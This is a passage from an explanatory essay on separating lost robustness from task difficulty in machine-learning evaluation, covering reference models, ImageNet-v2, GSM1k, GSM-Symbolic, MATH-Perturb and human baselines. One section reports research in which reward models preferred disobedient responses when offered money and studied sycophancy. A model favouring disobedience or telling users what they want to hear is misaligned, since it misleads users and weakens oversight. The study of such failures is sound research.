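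A source drop can also understate the loss of robustness. Another dataset contains microscope images of cells, and the task is to identify which genetic treatment the cells received. Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 29.9% on new batches of experiments, a source drop of 6.0 points. A mixed-trained model scored 39.8% on the new batches, so the target drop was 9.9 points. The source drop was smaller because the new batches were easier, mainly due to having slightly more of a cell type that models handle well.

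Training a model on both domains also tests whether one model can serve both. If that model does badly, the domains may conflict, which in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem means that no single classifier has a low combined error on the two.

Sometimes no target data is available for training. The source in-domain score can then be a reasonable substitute if there are many interchangeable domains. WILDS includes photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, randomly divided between training and testing. There is no reason to expect the test cameras to be harder on average, so the fall from 47.0 to 31.0 on the dataset's accuracy measure is probably mostly a loss of robustness. This argument wouldn't work for a single new hospital, whose patients could easily be harder cases.

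### Dividing instead of subtracting

The idea of measuring a system against one trained on the target is older than these studies. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, used it to compare methods for transferring sentiment classifiers between types of Amazon product. They defined two measures in terms of error rates:

transfer loss = cross-domain error − baseline's target in-domain error
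transfer ratio = cross-domain error ÷ baseline's target in-domain error

Glorot and colleagues averaged the ratio over all pairs of domains. The transfer loss resembles the target drop, but they preferred the ratio for large collections of domains that differ in difficulty. Suppose a transferred classifier misclassifies 7% of reviews in an easy domain, where a target-trained one misclassifies 2%, and that the figures in a hard domain are 25% and 20%. The transfer loss is 5 points in both domains, but the ratio is 3.5 in the easy one and 1.25 in the hard one. As with points and log-odds, the two measures reflect different assumptions about how errors grow. The ratio also becomes unstable when the reference error is close to zero.

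Glorot and colleagues' reference also differs from Calderon and colleagues', which affects the interpretation. The baseline was always a simple classifier that used the presence or absence of common words and phrases, while Glorot and colleagues' own method first learned a better representation of the text from unlabelled reviews. With that representation, a classifier trained on another product sometimes beat the baseline trained on the target, which gave a negative transfer loss. They attribute this to the quality of the learned features. The same features might have improved a target-trained classifier even more, so a negative transfer loss doesn't show that nothing was lost in moving between products. To allow for this, they also report the method's in-domain error divided by the baseline's. Across 22 product types, their best system improved more on the transfer ratio than on this in-domain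 ratio, which is better evidence that it helped transfer specifically.

References can be trained on very different amounts of data. In the same collection, the training set for books had 10,625 reviews and the one for automotive products had 362. A classifier trained on books could beat one trained on automotive reviews simply because it had nearly thirty times as many examples.

### General-purpose language models

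A general-purpose language model doesn't have an obvious source domain because its developers trained it on an enormous range of text. A tester usually can't retrain it on the target alone. For a reference, the tester can instead put a few solved examples from the target, known as demonstrations, into the prompt, or fine-tune the model on target data. These two references can give very different answers.

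Calderon and colleagues gave each model four solved examples as demonstrations and counted it as a domain shift when the examples came from a different domain than the question. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, GPT-3.5 had a source drop of 37.0 points on its worst shift, but its target drop never exceeded 2.4 points. The in-domain difference on that shift was therefore at least 34.6 points. Taken at face value, this means almost all of the source drop was due to the new domain being harder.

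But "harder" here means harder for GPT-3.5 with four demonstrations. It averaged 52.7 over the same three domains when the demonstrations came from the domain being tested, while a much smaller fine-tuned model averaged 74.4. Four examples were apparently too few for GPT-3.5 to learn what the task required. This partly explains its small target drop, since demonstrations from the target domain didn't help it much either.

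GPT-3.5's low in-domain score makes its small target drop look more impressive than it is, but a user without target data would still have been better off with GPT-3.5. With demonstrations from another domain, it averaged 51.9, while the fine-tuned model fell to 47.2 when moved to a new domain. Calderon and colleagues think models that learn from prompts are less strongly tied to the source domain because their parameters don't change.

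In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) used fine-tuning on the target as the reference. They studied reward models, which evaluate responses and can be used to train or monitor a language model. If developers can verify only some kinds of response, they have to hope that the reward model judges the others correctly. The researchers built 69 shifts to study this kind of generalization and collected 15 difficult ones in a benchmark called GENIES. In each case the reward model chooses which of two responses follows an instruction better, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

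For the ceiling, Clymer and colleagues tried seven ways of adapting the model to the target, with at most 650 target examples, and took the best accuracy. They call this target-tuned capability. They then divided the accuracy of the source-tuned model by it:

elicitation = accuracy after tuning on the source ÷ target-tuned capability

A version of the language model LLaMA tuned on Python programming reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history. Its elicitation was 87%, so the ceiling was about 97%. This ratio makes the transfer look somewhat better than it was, because guessing alone would give an elicitation above 50%. If we subtract 50 points from both accuracies, the model achieved about 73% of the possible improvement over guessing.

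Clymer and colleagues used the model's accuracy before any tuning as a second reference. Without tuning, the model simply picks the response it finds more predictable as text. They subtracted this accuracy from the tuned model's accuracy, divided the result by the ceiling, and called it differential elicitation. On shifts that were large but not designed to expose a particular failure, standard fine-tuning had an average differential elicitation of only 7%. Much of the apparent transfer between very different tasks was therefore present before the model saw any source examples. Neither the source drop nor the target drop would show this.

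The results were worse on shifts designed to separate following instructions from merely sounding right. Reward models tuned on ordinary instructions often preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Difficulty doesn't explain these failures well, since the ceiling was close to 100% on most shifts. Clymer and colleagues also report almost no correlation between accuracy and the ceiling, compared with a correlation of 0.7 between accuracy and the untuned model's score. The gap between low accuracy and a high ceiling is much stronger evidence than the near-zero correlation, because a ceiling that hardly varies can't account for much of the variation in accuracy.

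On the 15 GENIES shifts, some methods that work with the model's internal activations transferred better than standard fine-tuning. The best of them, which looks for a direction in the activations that separates good responses from bad ones, had a differential elicitation of 12% out of a possible 48%, compared with 4% for standard fine-tuning. But when trained on the target itself, it reached only 86% accuracy, while fine-tuning reached 94%. Comparing each method with its own in-domain score would have given the first an advantage for having a lower one, and using a common ceiling prevents this. Even the best method was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts. However, the 15 shifts aren't typical, because the researchers selected them partly for how badly standard fine-tuning did on them.

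A target-tuned ceiling can be too high for two reasons. Tuning may teach the model new facts or skills instead of drawing out ones it already had, which is why Clymer and colleagues limited the number of examples. The model may also use accidental clues. In their tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, some prompts gave away the correct answer, so they calculated that ceiling with a cleaned version of the target data. Both problems make the loss of robustness look larger than it is, while too little target training makes it look smaller.

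There is also disagreement about what counts as a loss. Clymer and colleagues want to evaluate the tuning method, so if a reward model does badly in Spanish because the original language model saw little Spanish, they attribute this to limited capability. For someone using the whole system in Spanish, the same shortfall is a loss of robustness, because more Spanish in training would have prevented it. Testers need to decide which stage of training they are evaluating before they choose the ceiling.

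For current models, it seems sensible to report more than one reference on the same target items. Suppose a model scores 75% with source demonstrations, 77% with target demonstrations and 88% after fine-tuning on target examples. The two-point gain from target demonstrations suggests a small loss of robustness, while the 13-point gain from fine-tuning suggests a large one. If a few hundred examples are enough to reach 88%, the model probably had most of the necessary ability already. If it takes many thousands, the model may have acquired the ability during fine-tuning, so not all of the 13 points can be counted as a failure to transfer existing ability.

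## Rebuilt and altered test sets

Outsiders can't retrain the largest language models, and even developers rarely train a second system just for comparison. Testers can instead build a second test, meant to be exactly as hard as the first, and give both to the same system. If the tests really are equally hard, difficulty can't explain a lower score on the second. Either the system failed to carry its ability over to the new items, or its first score overstated that ability.

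A tester can rebuild a test by repeating the original procedure with new material, or alter it by changing details of existing items that shouldn't matter, such as the names and numbers in a word problem. Rebuilt items may be harder in ways that nobody notices. Altered items can be compared directly with their originals, which makes the comparison more precise, but the alteration may itself add difficulty. In two of the best-known cases, later researchers found that the new test was probably harder than its builders had believed.

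### ImageNet-v2

ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes such as goldfish or throne. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers against the same test images, and many suspected that the scores overstated how well the classifiers would do on new images. Recht and colleagues, whose rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set was mentioned earlier, also rebuilt the ImageNet test set.

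They took new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site ImageNet's makers had used, and chose images uploaded around the same time as ImageNet's. Search results often don't show what the label says, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and ticked those that contained an object of a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. A clear photograph of a goldfish might reach 100%, while one with a tiny or half-hidden fish would get less.

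Recht and colleagues used selection frequency to match the difficulty of the two tests. They mixed some of the original ImageNet images into the grids to measure how often workers selected them. For each class, they then drew ten new images with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals. If 40% of the original goldfish images had a frequency between 60% and 80%, four of the ten new ones came from that band. The new test, ImageNet-v2, had 10,000 images and was slightly easier by this measure, with an average selection frequency of 73% compared with 71% for the original.

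Models nevertheless scored about 11 to 14 points lower on the new test set. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and their old scores closely predicted their new ones. A later section discusses this pattern.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

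The adaptivity gap is the amount by which years of tuning had inflated scores on the old images. The distribution gap is the difference between the sources of the old and new images. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point, far too little to explain the drop. Later models dropped slightly less than earlier ones. If tuning were the main cause, they should have dropped further, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which this comparison would not show.

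To examine the remaining factor, the distribution gap, they built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs and checked all the labels by hand.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% for every image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

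Accuracy clearly depends on selection frequency. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that classifiers generalize badly to slightly harder images, which combines the two explanations. However, a new test set with an average selection frequency of 85% should be easier than the original, which averaged 71%, yet models scored 3.2 points lower on it.

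### What noisy matching does

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives a likely reason. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would accept it. Matching on these estimates selects images whose estimates were too high.

They illustrate this with two piles of coins. The coins in the first pile always land heads, and those in the second are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the coins from the second pile that landed heads every time. Over those ten flips, the kept coins match the first pile perfectly. Over the next ten, about half of the kept coins' flips will land tails.

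The Flickr pool resembles the pile of fair coins because it contained many poor images, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. If eight of ten workers accept a Flickr image, it is fairly likely to be a mediocre image that scored well by chance, which is less likely for an ImageNet image with the same score. Matching images by score therefore tends to pair a good ImageNet image with a slightly worse Flickr one.

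Engstrom and colleagues show the size of this effect in a simplified model. They describe true selection frequencies with beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. In the Flickr pool the parameters are α and β, and in ImageNet they are α + 1 and β, which shifts the curve upwards. Each of n workers accepts an image with a probability equal to its true frequency. If the tester selects Flickr images so that the observed frequencies match ImageNet's, the true frequencies in the selected set follow a mixture:

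n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr distribution

The first weight applies to the intended distribution and the second to the unfiltered pool, as if a fraction of the images had skipped selection.

For example, with α = β = 2 and ten workers, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14. The average true frequency is 0.6 in ImageNet and 0.5 in the pool, so the matched set's true average is 0.714 × 0.6 + 0.286 × 0.5 = 0.571 instead of the intended 0.6. The tester can't detect this shortfall from the votes used for matching, because the images were selected to make the observed average 0.6. With 40 workers the true average would be 0.591, and it approaches 0.6 as the number of workers grows.

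Collecting new votes can reveal the problem. Engstrom and colleagues showed each image from both tests to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original test and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. The new images were therefore 4.5 points less recognizable, although the first measurement had made them look 2 points more recognizable. Both averages were higher than in 2019, probably because the new study screened its workers and paid them more. The workers didn't know which test an image came from, so these changes shouldn't have favoured either test.

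The 2019 votes showed signs of the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the selection with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noisier votes let in harder images.

They then estimated how models would score on ImageNet-v2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the original images. Reweighting the images by the new votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. That figure is still too large, because even 40 votes are noisy. A standard correction, which extrapolates from how the estimate changes when a worker's votes are left out, reduced it to 4.6. A full statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5, compared with 11.7 ± 1.0 before any correction. On this estimate, differences in selection frequency account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

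The correction rests on several assumptions:

- Workers differ only by chance. In reality some tick more images than others whatever they see, and Engstrom and colleagues expect that allowing for this would explain more of the drop.
- The true frequencies, and the accuracy of models at each frequency, follow smooth curves of a certain form. The results held up when the researchers varied the number of free parameters.
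- Workers apply the same criteria as in the past. The ImageNet images had passed two rounds of judging, years apart, while the new ones had passed only the later round. If the criteria had shifted, the original images would have an advantage that the correction misses.

Attributing the 8.1 points to difficulty also requires assuming that images with low selection frequencies are harder for any classifier, including a robust one. That is plausible when the object is barely visible, but less so when the image shows a clear but unusual example that some workers didn't recognize as belonging to the class. A better-trained classifier might handle such an image easily. Selection frequency also differs from people's accuracy in naming what they see, which other researchers have measured on ImageNet-v2.

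The remaining 3.6 points could be a loss of robustness, inflation of the old scores, or bias that the correction missed. Nobody had set aside a second sample from the original source, so the data can't separate these explanations. The correction also weakens the argument against inflation, because the better models no longer clearly drop less than the others once it is applied.

The same bias can arise whenever a tester matches items on a noisy measure and the new pool is harder on average. For example, a tester might keep only the new questions that a few reference models answer correctly as often as the old ones. Some of these will be questions on which the models were lucky. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing items with one set of measurements and checking their difficulty with another.

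### GSM1k

The suspicion that old scores are inflated is stronger for language models, because their training data comes from the internet, where many tests are available. In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that need only grade-school arithmetic. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a rebuilt version from Scale AI. People wrote all of its problems without help from language models, so no model tested in the study could have seen them in training.

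To control difficulty, the researchers estimated how many steps each GSM8K problem took and asked the writers for new problems with the same distribution of steps. They also discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person had to reach the same answer independently, and the final set contained 1,205.

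They then checked whether the matching had worked. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

These checks are better than those most tests get, though none is decisive. Problems that look alike may not be equally hard. With only 14 annotators, the difference in solving speed has a margin of error of about 0.8 problems, so the new set could be somewhat harder despite the higher average. The two old models probably solved few problems of either kind, and scores that low give little information about difficulty.

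The pattern of results is more convincing. Some models' scores dropped by up to 8 points, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k. The leading models of the time hardly dropped, and some Claude models did slightly better. A harder test should have lowered every model's score, so the drops in particular families are more likely due to those models than to the test. The argument is a little weaker for the strongest models, which were close enough to 100% that a slightly harder test would have lowered their scores by only a point or so.

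To find out whether contamination caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text that was in their training data. The models that assigned higher probabilities tended to drop further, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36, and there were clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models barely dropped, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

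Scores on an old test can therefore be inflated even if no test item has leaked. Developers may gather training problems that resemble the benchmark, or choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. A leak can also have little effect on scores, since a model that can already solve the problems gains nothing from remembering them. Even the models whose scores dropped had learned more than memorized answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

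### New names and numbers

Rebuilding a test takes many writers and checkers, but a computer can alter an existing one thousands of times. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and added rules to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring whole numbers of people. They filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 versions of the 100-problem test, which they gave to 25 models.

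The solution method is the same in every version, so only the numbers could make one version harder than another. The researchers chose number ranges close to those in GSM8K, reviewed ten samples of each template by hand, and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the centre of their scores on the altered versions, often by more than a standard deviation. For some models, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, and changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a hint of contamination and as evidence that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

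GSM-Symbolic also points to the spread in scores between versions of the test, which was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that makes occasional random slips could easily produce gaps that large. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, the best and worst of 50 tests with 100 problems each would differ by about 18 points on average. The real spread from chance would be smaller, because models get some problems nearly always right and others nearly always wrong.

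Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the same models again. They used a statistical model in log-odds:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline of the template + effect of being an altered version

Giving every template its own baseline matters because 50 versions of one problem are not independent evidence. Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change. The researchers also tried four new formats that reworded the worked examples in the prompt or asked for the solution as computer code, and 5 of the 8 models had no significant change under any of them.

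They also found that the altered problems contained systematically larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the GSM-Symbolic paper had claimed. To control for this, they included in the statistical model the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, which roughly measures how many digits a solver has to handle. Half of the remaining cases were then no longer statistically significant. Harder arithmetic therefore probably explains part of what looked like a failure to reason.

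The reanalysis doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because each model answered only 100 original problems, too few to reliably detect a drop of two or three points. The small number of originals is also a reason to doubt the pattern across the 21 models, since they all answered the same 100. If those problems happened to have numbers that were easy to work with, every model would score lower on the altered versions, and the agreement between models would add little evidence.

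A tester can also separate arithmetic from reasoning by sorting the mistakes by type. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares GSM8K problems with renumbered versions and counts logical errors, such as a wrong plan, separately from arithmetic errors. At the first level of renumbering, logical errors rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B, 4 for Mistral 7B and only about 1 for GPT-4o, and fell by 2 for Llama 3.2 3B. Arithmetic errors rose steadily as the numbers got larger. The extra logical errors are a better sign of lost robustness or contamination than the arithmetic errors, since larger numbers don't require a different plan.

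### Extra clauses and changed rules

The most widely discussed result from GSM-Symbolic was that adding irrelevant details to problems lowered the scores of every model tested, in the worst case by over 65 points. In one altered problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 190, because small kiwis still count, but two of the models subtracted the five and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted this as a critical flaw in the models' ability to tell which information is relevant.

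The altered question is supposed to have the same correct answer as before, but it does only if readers agree that the added clause is irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a repeat of the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The altered problems from the first experiment were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. GPT-5.5, from a different developer, then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and accepted only 117. One rejected clause said that a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which a sensible reader might well take into account.

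With all the clauses included, scores dropped about as much as in 2024. On the 117 accepted problems, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o, whose score fell from 94.9% to 63.0% in the original study, also showed no clear drop on the accepted problems, so the difference seems to come more from the wording of the clauses than from progress in the models.

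However, the judge was a language model. It may have rejected clauses that would mislead language models but that people would easily ignore, in which case the audit removed the failures it was supposed to test for. A second model, Claude Opus, agreed with the judge only weakly and accepted 36% of the clauses, though the drops were indistinguishable from zero there too. With 117 problems, a real drop of a few points could also go unnoticed. To settle how ambiguous the clauses are, people would need to solve the same problems with and without them.

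Another kind of alteration changes a rule that people normally assume. A tester might ask for 27 + 35 in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so the answer is 63 instead of 62. Researchers call these counterfactual tasks. The method of column addition is the same, so a system that adds well in base 10 and badly in base 9 may have learned habits that work only in base 10. But people who have practised base 10 since childhood would also make more mistakes in base 9, so the tester can't assume that the two are equally hard. A simple question beforehand, such as which number follows 8, helps to check that the system has understood the rule. The tester can also compare the system's results with those of people on such tasks, including altered analogies.

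### Alterations that are harder on purpose

In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues made two altered versions of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. The simple version changes details but can still be solved by the original method. The hard version changes just as little of the wording, but the original method no longer works. Twelve doctoral students wrote the new problems, and a second person checked each answer.

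The models in the study date from early 2025 or before:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The simple version is the matched test here, and most models lost little on it. The large drops are on the hard version, and Huang and colleagues attribute them both to a bias towards familiar patterns of reasoning and to the version's greater difficulty. It is harder by design, since they asked the writers for problems that need harder skills, for instance with polynomials of higher degree. The scores alone can't show how much of the drop is due to the bias.

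Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each model and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to applying a remembered method where it didn't fit. For example, one original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in order, and the problem asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third, which is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

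These errors are good evidence of a loss of robustness, because the wrong answer points to the old problem. But 40% of 20 is only eight cases, and the judgment is partly subjective. A person who had just practised the original might also fall into the trap, so the share may include errors that a robust solver would also have made.

### Separating contamination from the rest

A fresh test from the original domain is most useful as a third measurement. Suppose the system that fell from 90 to 75 in the new domain scores 84 on a fresh, well-matched test in its original domain. Then 6 of the 15 points come from a first score inflated by contamination or tuning to the old test. The other 9 still have to be divided between greater difficulty and lost robustness.

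The comparison with a target-trained system can do that. In the earlier example, such a system scored 80 in the new domain. The target drop is still 80 − 75 = 5, because it doesn't involve the source score. The in-domain difference shrinks from 90 − 80 = 10 to 84 − 80 = 4. Without the fresh test, we would have counted the 6 points of inflation as difficulty of the new domain.

MATH-Perturb varies this method by altering 164 problems from the part of MATH that developers are free to train on and 115 from the part reserved for testing. MetaMath-13B, a model specialized in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training part but only 7.3% of their simple alterations. On problems from the test part, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple alterations. If the alterations had made problems harder in general, the scores should have fallen in both parts. The fall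 in only the training part is strong evidence that the model had memorized problems. o1-mini scored almost the same on the originals and simple alterations from the training part, at 93.9% and 93.3%.

A fresh test can't always separate the explanations. If it is unintentionally harder, as ImageNet-v2 probably was, the resulting drop in scores looks like contamination. Models known to be uncontaminated help, because they should score the same on both tests if the tests are equally hard, but outsiders can rarely be sure what a current model trained on.

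A fresh test can also fail to reveal inflated scores. If developers train a model on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K, its scores will rise on GSM1k as well. The model will have become better at such problems, but the improvement may not extend to other kinds of mathematics. If it doesn't, a drop in a new domain would be a loss of robustness, and comparing scores on the two matched tests would not show it.

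Contamination of the target test has the opposite effect. If the target domain's test items were in the training data, the score of 75 is too high, and the system's true loss is larger than it appears. The tester then needs a fresh test in the target domain too.

A new test set can also end up in training data. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first, but they had to send the problems to other companies' servers to test those companies' models, and they promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. A newer model that does equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k may have trained on both.

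## Human performance as a measure of difficulty

A tester who isn't sure that two tests are equally hard can give both to people. If people do equally well in both domains and a model does worse in the new one, testers usually conclude that the new items are no harder and that the model has lost robustness. If people's scores fall too, as in the earlier example where they fell from 95% to 88%, the tester subtracts that drop from the model's.

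The human scores show that the new items contain enough information for somebody to answer them, so defective questions can't be the main cause of the drop. But they don't show what a comparable system would score after training on the target domain, because people draw on a lifetime of experience that no such system has. The method therefore still depends on the earlier assumption that the new domain is harder for a robust system by the same amount as for people.

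Even then, the comparison is fair only if people work under comparable conditions in both domains:

- They need equally clear instructions. A model may have learned from thousands of examples how detailed an answer should be, and people who have to guess will lose points for style.
- They need the same motivation. Workers paid per item may hurry through long or dull material and make mistakes that have little to do with its difficulty.
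- They need the same expertise. If heart specialists score 95% on questions about the heart and 80% on questions about skin, the drop reflects their training more than the questions.
- They need the same time, or the tester has to record how long they take. Without a time limit, people can work longer on harder items and still get the same score.

### Photographs

Recht and colleagues found drops of 11 to 14 points on ImageNet-v2, a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test. It is a good case for this method because Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the drop to less recognizable images. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gave images from both ImageNet and ImageNet-v2 to five people, all co-authors.

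Sorting photographs into 1,000 classes is an unusual task for people, since 118 of the classes are breeds of dog. The five labellers therefore trained on original ImageNet images, with immediate feedback, and wrote a guide to classes that are easily confused. They didn't train on ImageNet-v2, so they faced the same shift as the models. Each then labelled 1,000 images from each test, in random order, and could consult example images for every class. Three of the five had seen the test images at least six months earlier while checking labels, but their results were similar to those of the other two.

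The researchers also changed the scoring. A photograph of a desk may also show a laptop and a mug, but ImageNet accepts only one label. Three of the labelers reviewed the predictions of 72 models and accepted every label that fitted the image. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the ImageNet images.

| | All classes, ImageNet | All classes, ImageNet-v2 | Objects only, ImageNet | Objects only, ImageNet-v2 |
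|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an older model | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

Across all classes, every model dropped by 5 to 8 points, while no person's two scores differed by more than one point. Person D lost 0.9 points and the best model lost 5.9. They started from nearly the same score, so measuring their drops in log-odds instead of points would hardly change the comparison. With 1,000 images per test, the tests could miss a true human drop of about two points, but not one of six.

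This seems to contradict the finding that the new images are less recognizable, but people may have made up for poorer images by looking at them for longer, which would not show up in their scores. The five people spent from a few seconds to 40 minutes on an image, and their median time was a minute or less for 756 of the original images but only 714 of the new ones. On these quicker images, the best model's score dropped by 3.9 points instead of 5.9. All five people labelled these images almost perfectly in both tests, so the remaining 3.9-point drop is reasonable evidence of a loss of robustness.

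Shankar and colleagues argue that the human results prove that classifiers with equal accuracy on both tests exist. They are right, but this doesn't show that a machine could learn to be one from ImageNet. The best model in the table had also trained on a billion photographs from Instagram, and its accuracy still dropped.

In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measure an image's difficulty by its minimum viewing time, which is how long the image must flash on a screen for people to be able to say what object it showed. The flashes lasted between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, according to the news site The Decoder. The images came from ImageNet and ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. Mayo and colleagues found that such collections contain many images that people recognize very easily, which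 helps explain how models can score well on them and still be worse than people at recognizing objects.

With these measurements, a tester can compare ImageNet and ObjectNet images that need the same viewing time. If a model does worse on the ObjectNet images, difficulty for people can't explain the gap. Viewing time also distinguishes between images that everyone eventually gets right. But a short flash is hard for people partly because they can't move their eyes around the image. A classifier has no such limit, so two images that need the same viewing time may not be equally hard for it.

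### Reading passages from new sources

SQuAD, a 2016 test, consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from the paragraph. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new tests by almost the same procedure, one from Wikipedia again and the others from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They kept the original instructions, pay and passage lengths so that the source of the text would be the only important difference. They then ran more than 100 existing SQuAD models on the new tests.

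The students and postdoctoral researchers among the paper's authors provided the human scores by answering about 1,000 questions from each test. They first practised on 500 SQuAD questions and compared their answers with the accepted ones. This practice met the requirement for clear instructions, since SQuAD's scoring measures how many words an answer shares with an accepted answer, so a correct answer with too much detail loses points.

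The first two columns of figures below show drops from the original SQuAD, in points out of 100. The last two show drops from the new Wikipedia test, found by subtraction. Minus signs mark improvements.

| Source of the passages | Models, from original | People, from original | Models, from new Wikipedia | People, from new Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia test | about 1.5 | 2.7 | – | – |
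| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | about 2.3 | −2.6 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | about 12.5 | 0.2 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | about 15.9 | 0.3 |

The new Wikipedia test is the better baseline because it shares its question writers and procedure with the other three. People scored 2.7 points lower on it than on the original, so the change of source explains almost none of their drop on Reddit and Amazon. Measured from the new Wikipedia test, people lost almost nothing on Amazon reviews, while models lost about 16 points. People scored 2.6 points higher on newspaper articles than on Wikipedia for no obvious reason, so a difference of two or three points between human scores probably means little.

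XLNet, then the leading model, tied with people at 95.1 on the original test and scored 0.1 points below them on the new Wikipedia test. On Amazon reviews, people scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7. A variant called XLNet-123 scored 0.2 points below XLNet on the original test but reached 85.7 on the Amazon reviews, so at least 4 points of XLNet's drop were avoidable.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the drops can't be due entirely to questions that no system could answer reliably. The new questions could still be harder for models in a way that people don't notice. In samples of 192 questions per test, 8.3% of the original SQuAD questions required general knowledge to connect the question's wording with the passage's, compared with 20.3% for Reddit and 18.8% for Amazon. People have this knowledge, so their scores hardly changed. If a model could acquire it by training on reviews, then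 lacking it counts as a loss of robustness. Results from some models trained on five more question-answering datasets suggest that this is partly possible. The best of them beat every model trained only on SQuAD on both Reddit and Amazon, but many of the others showed little or no gain in robustness, and all remained well below people.

Human scores can also reveal that a test is harder. People score 10 points lower on NewsQA, another set of questions about news articles, than on SQuAD, which different researchers built in a different way. A tester who moved a model from SQuAD to NewsQA and ignored this gap would blame the model for much of the drop in its score that the new questions and scoring had caused.

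### Analogies in altered alphabets

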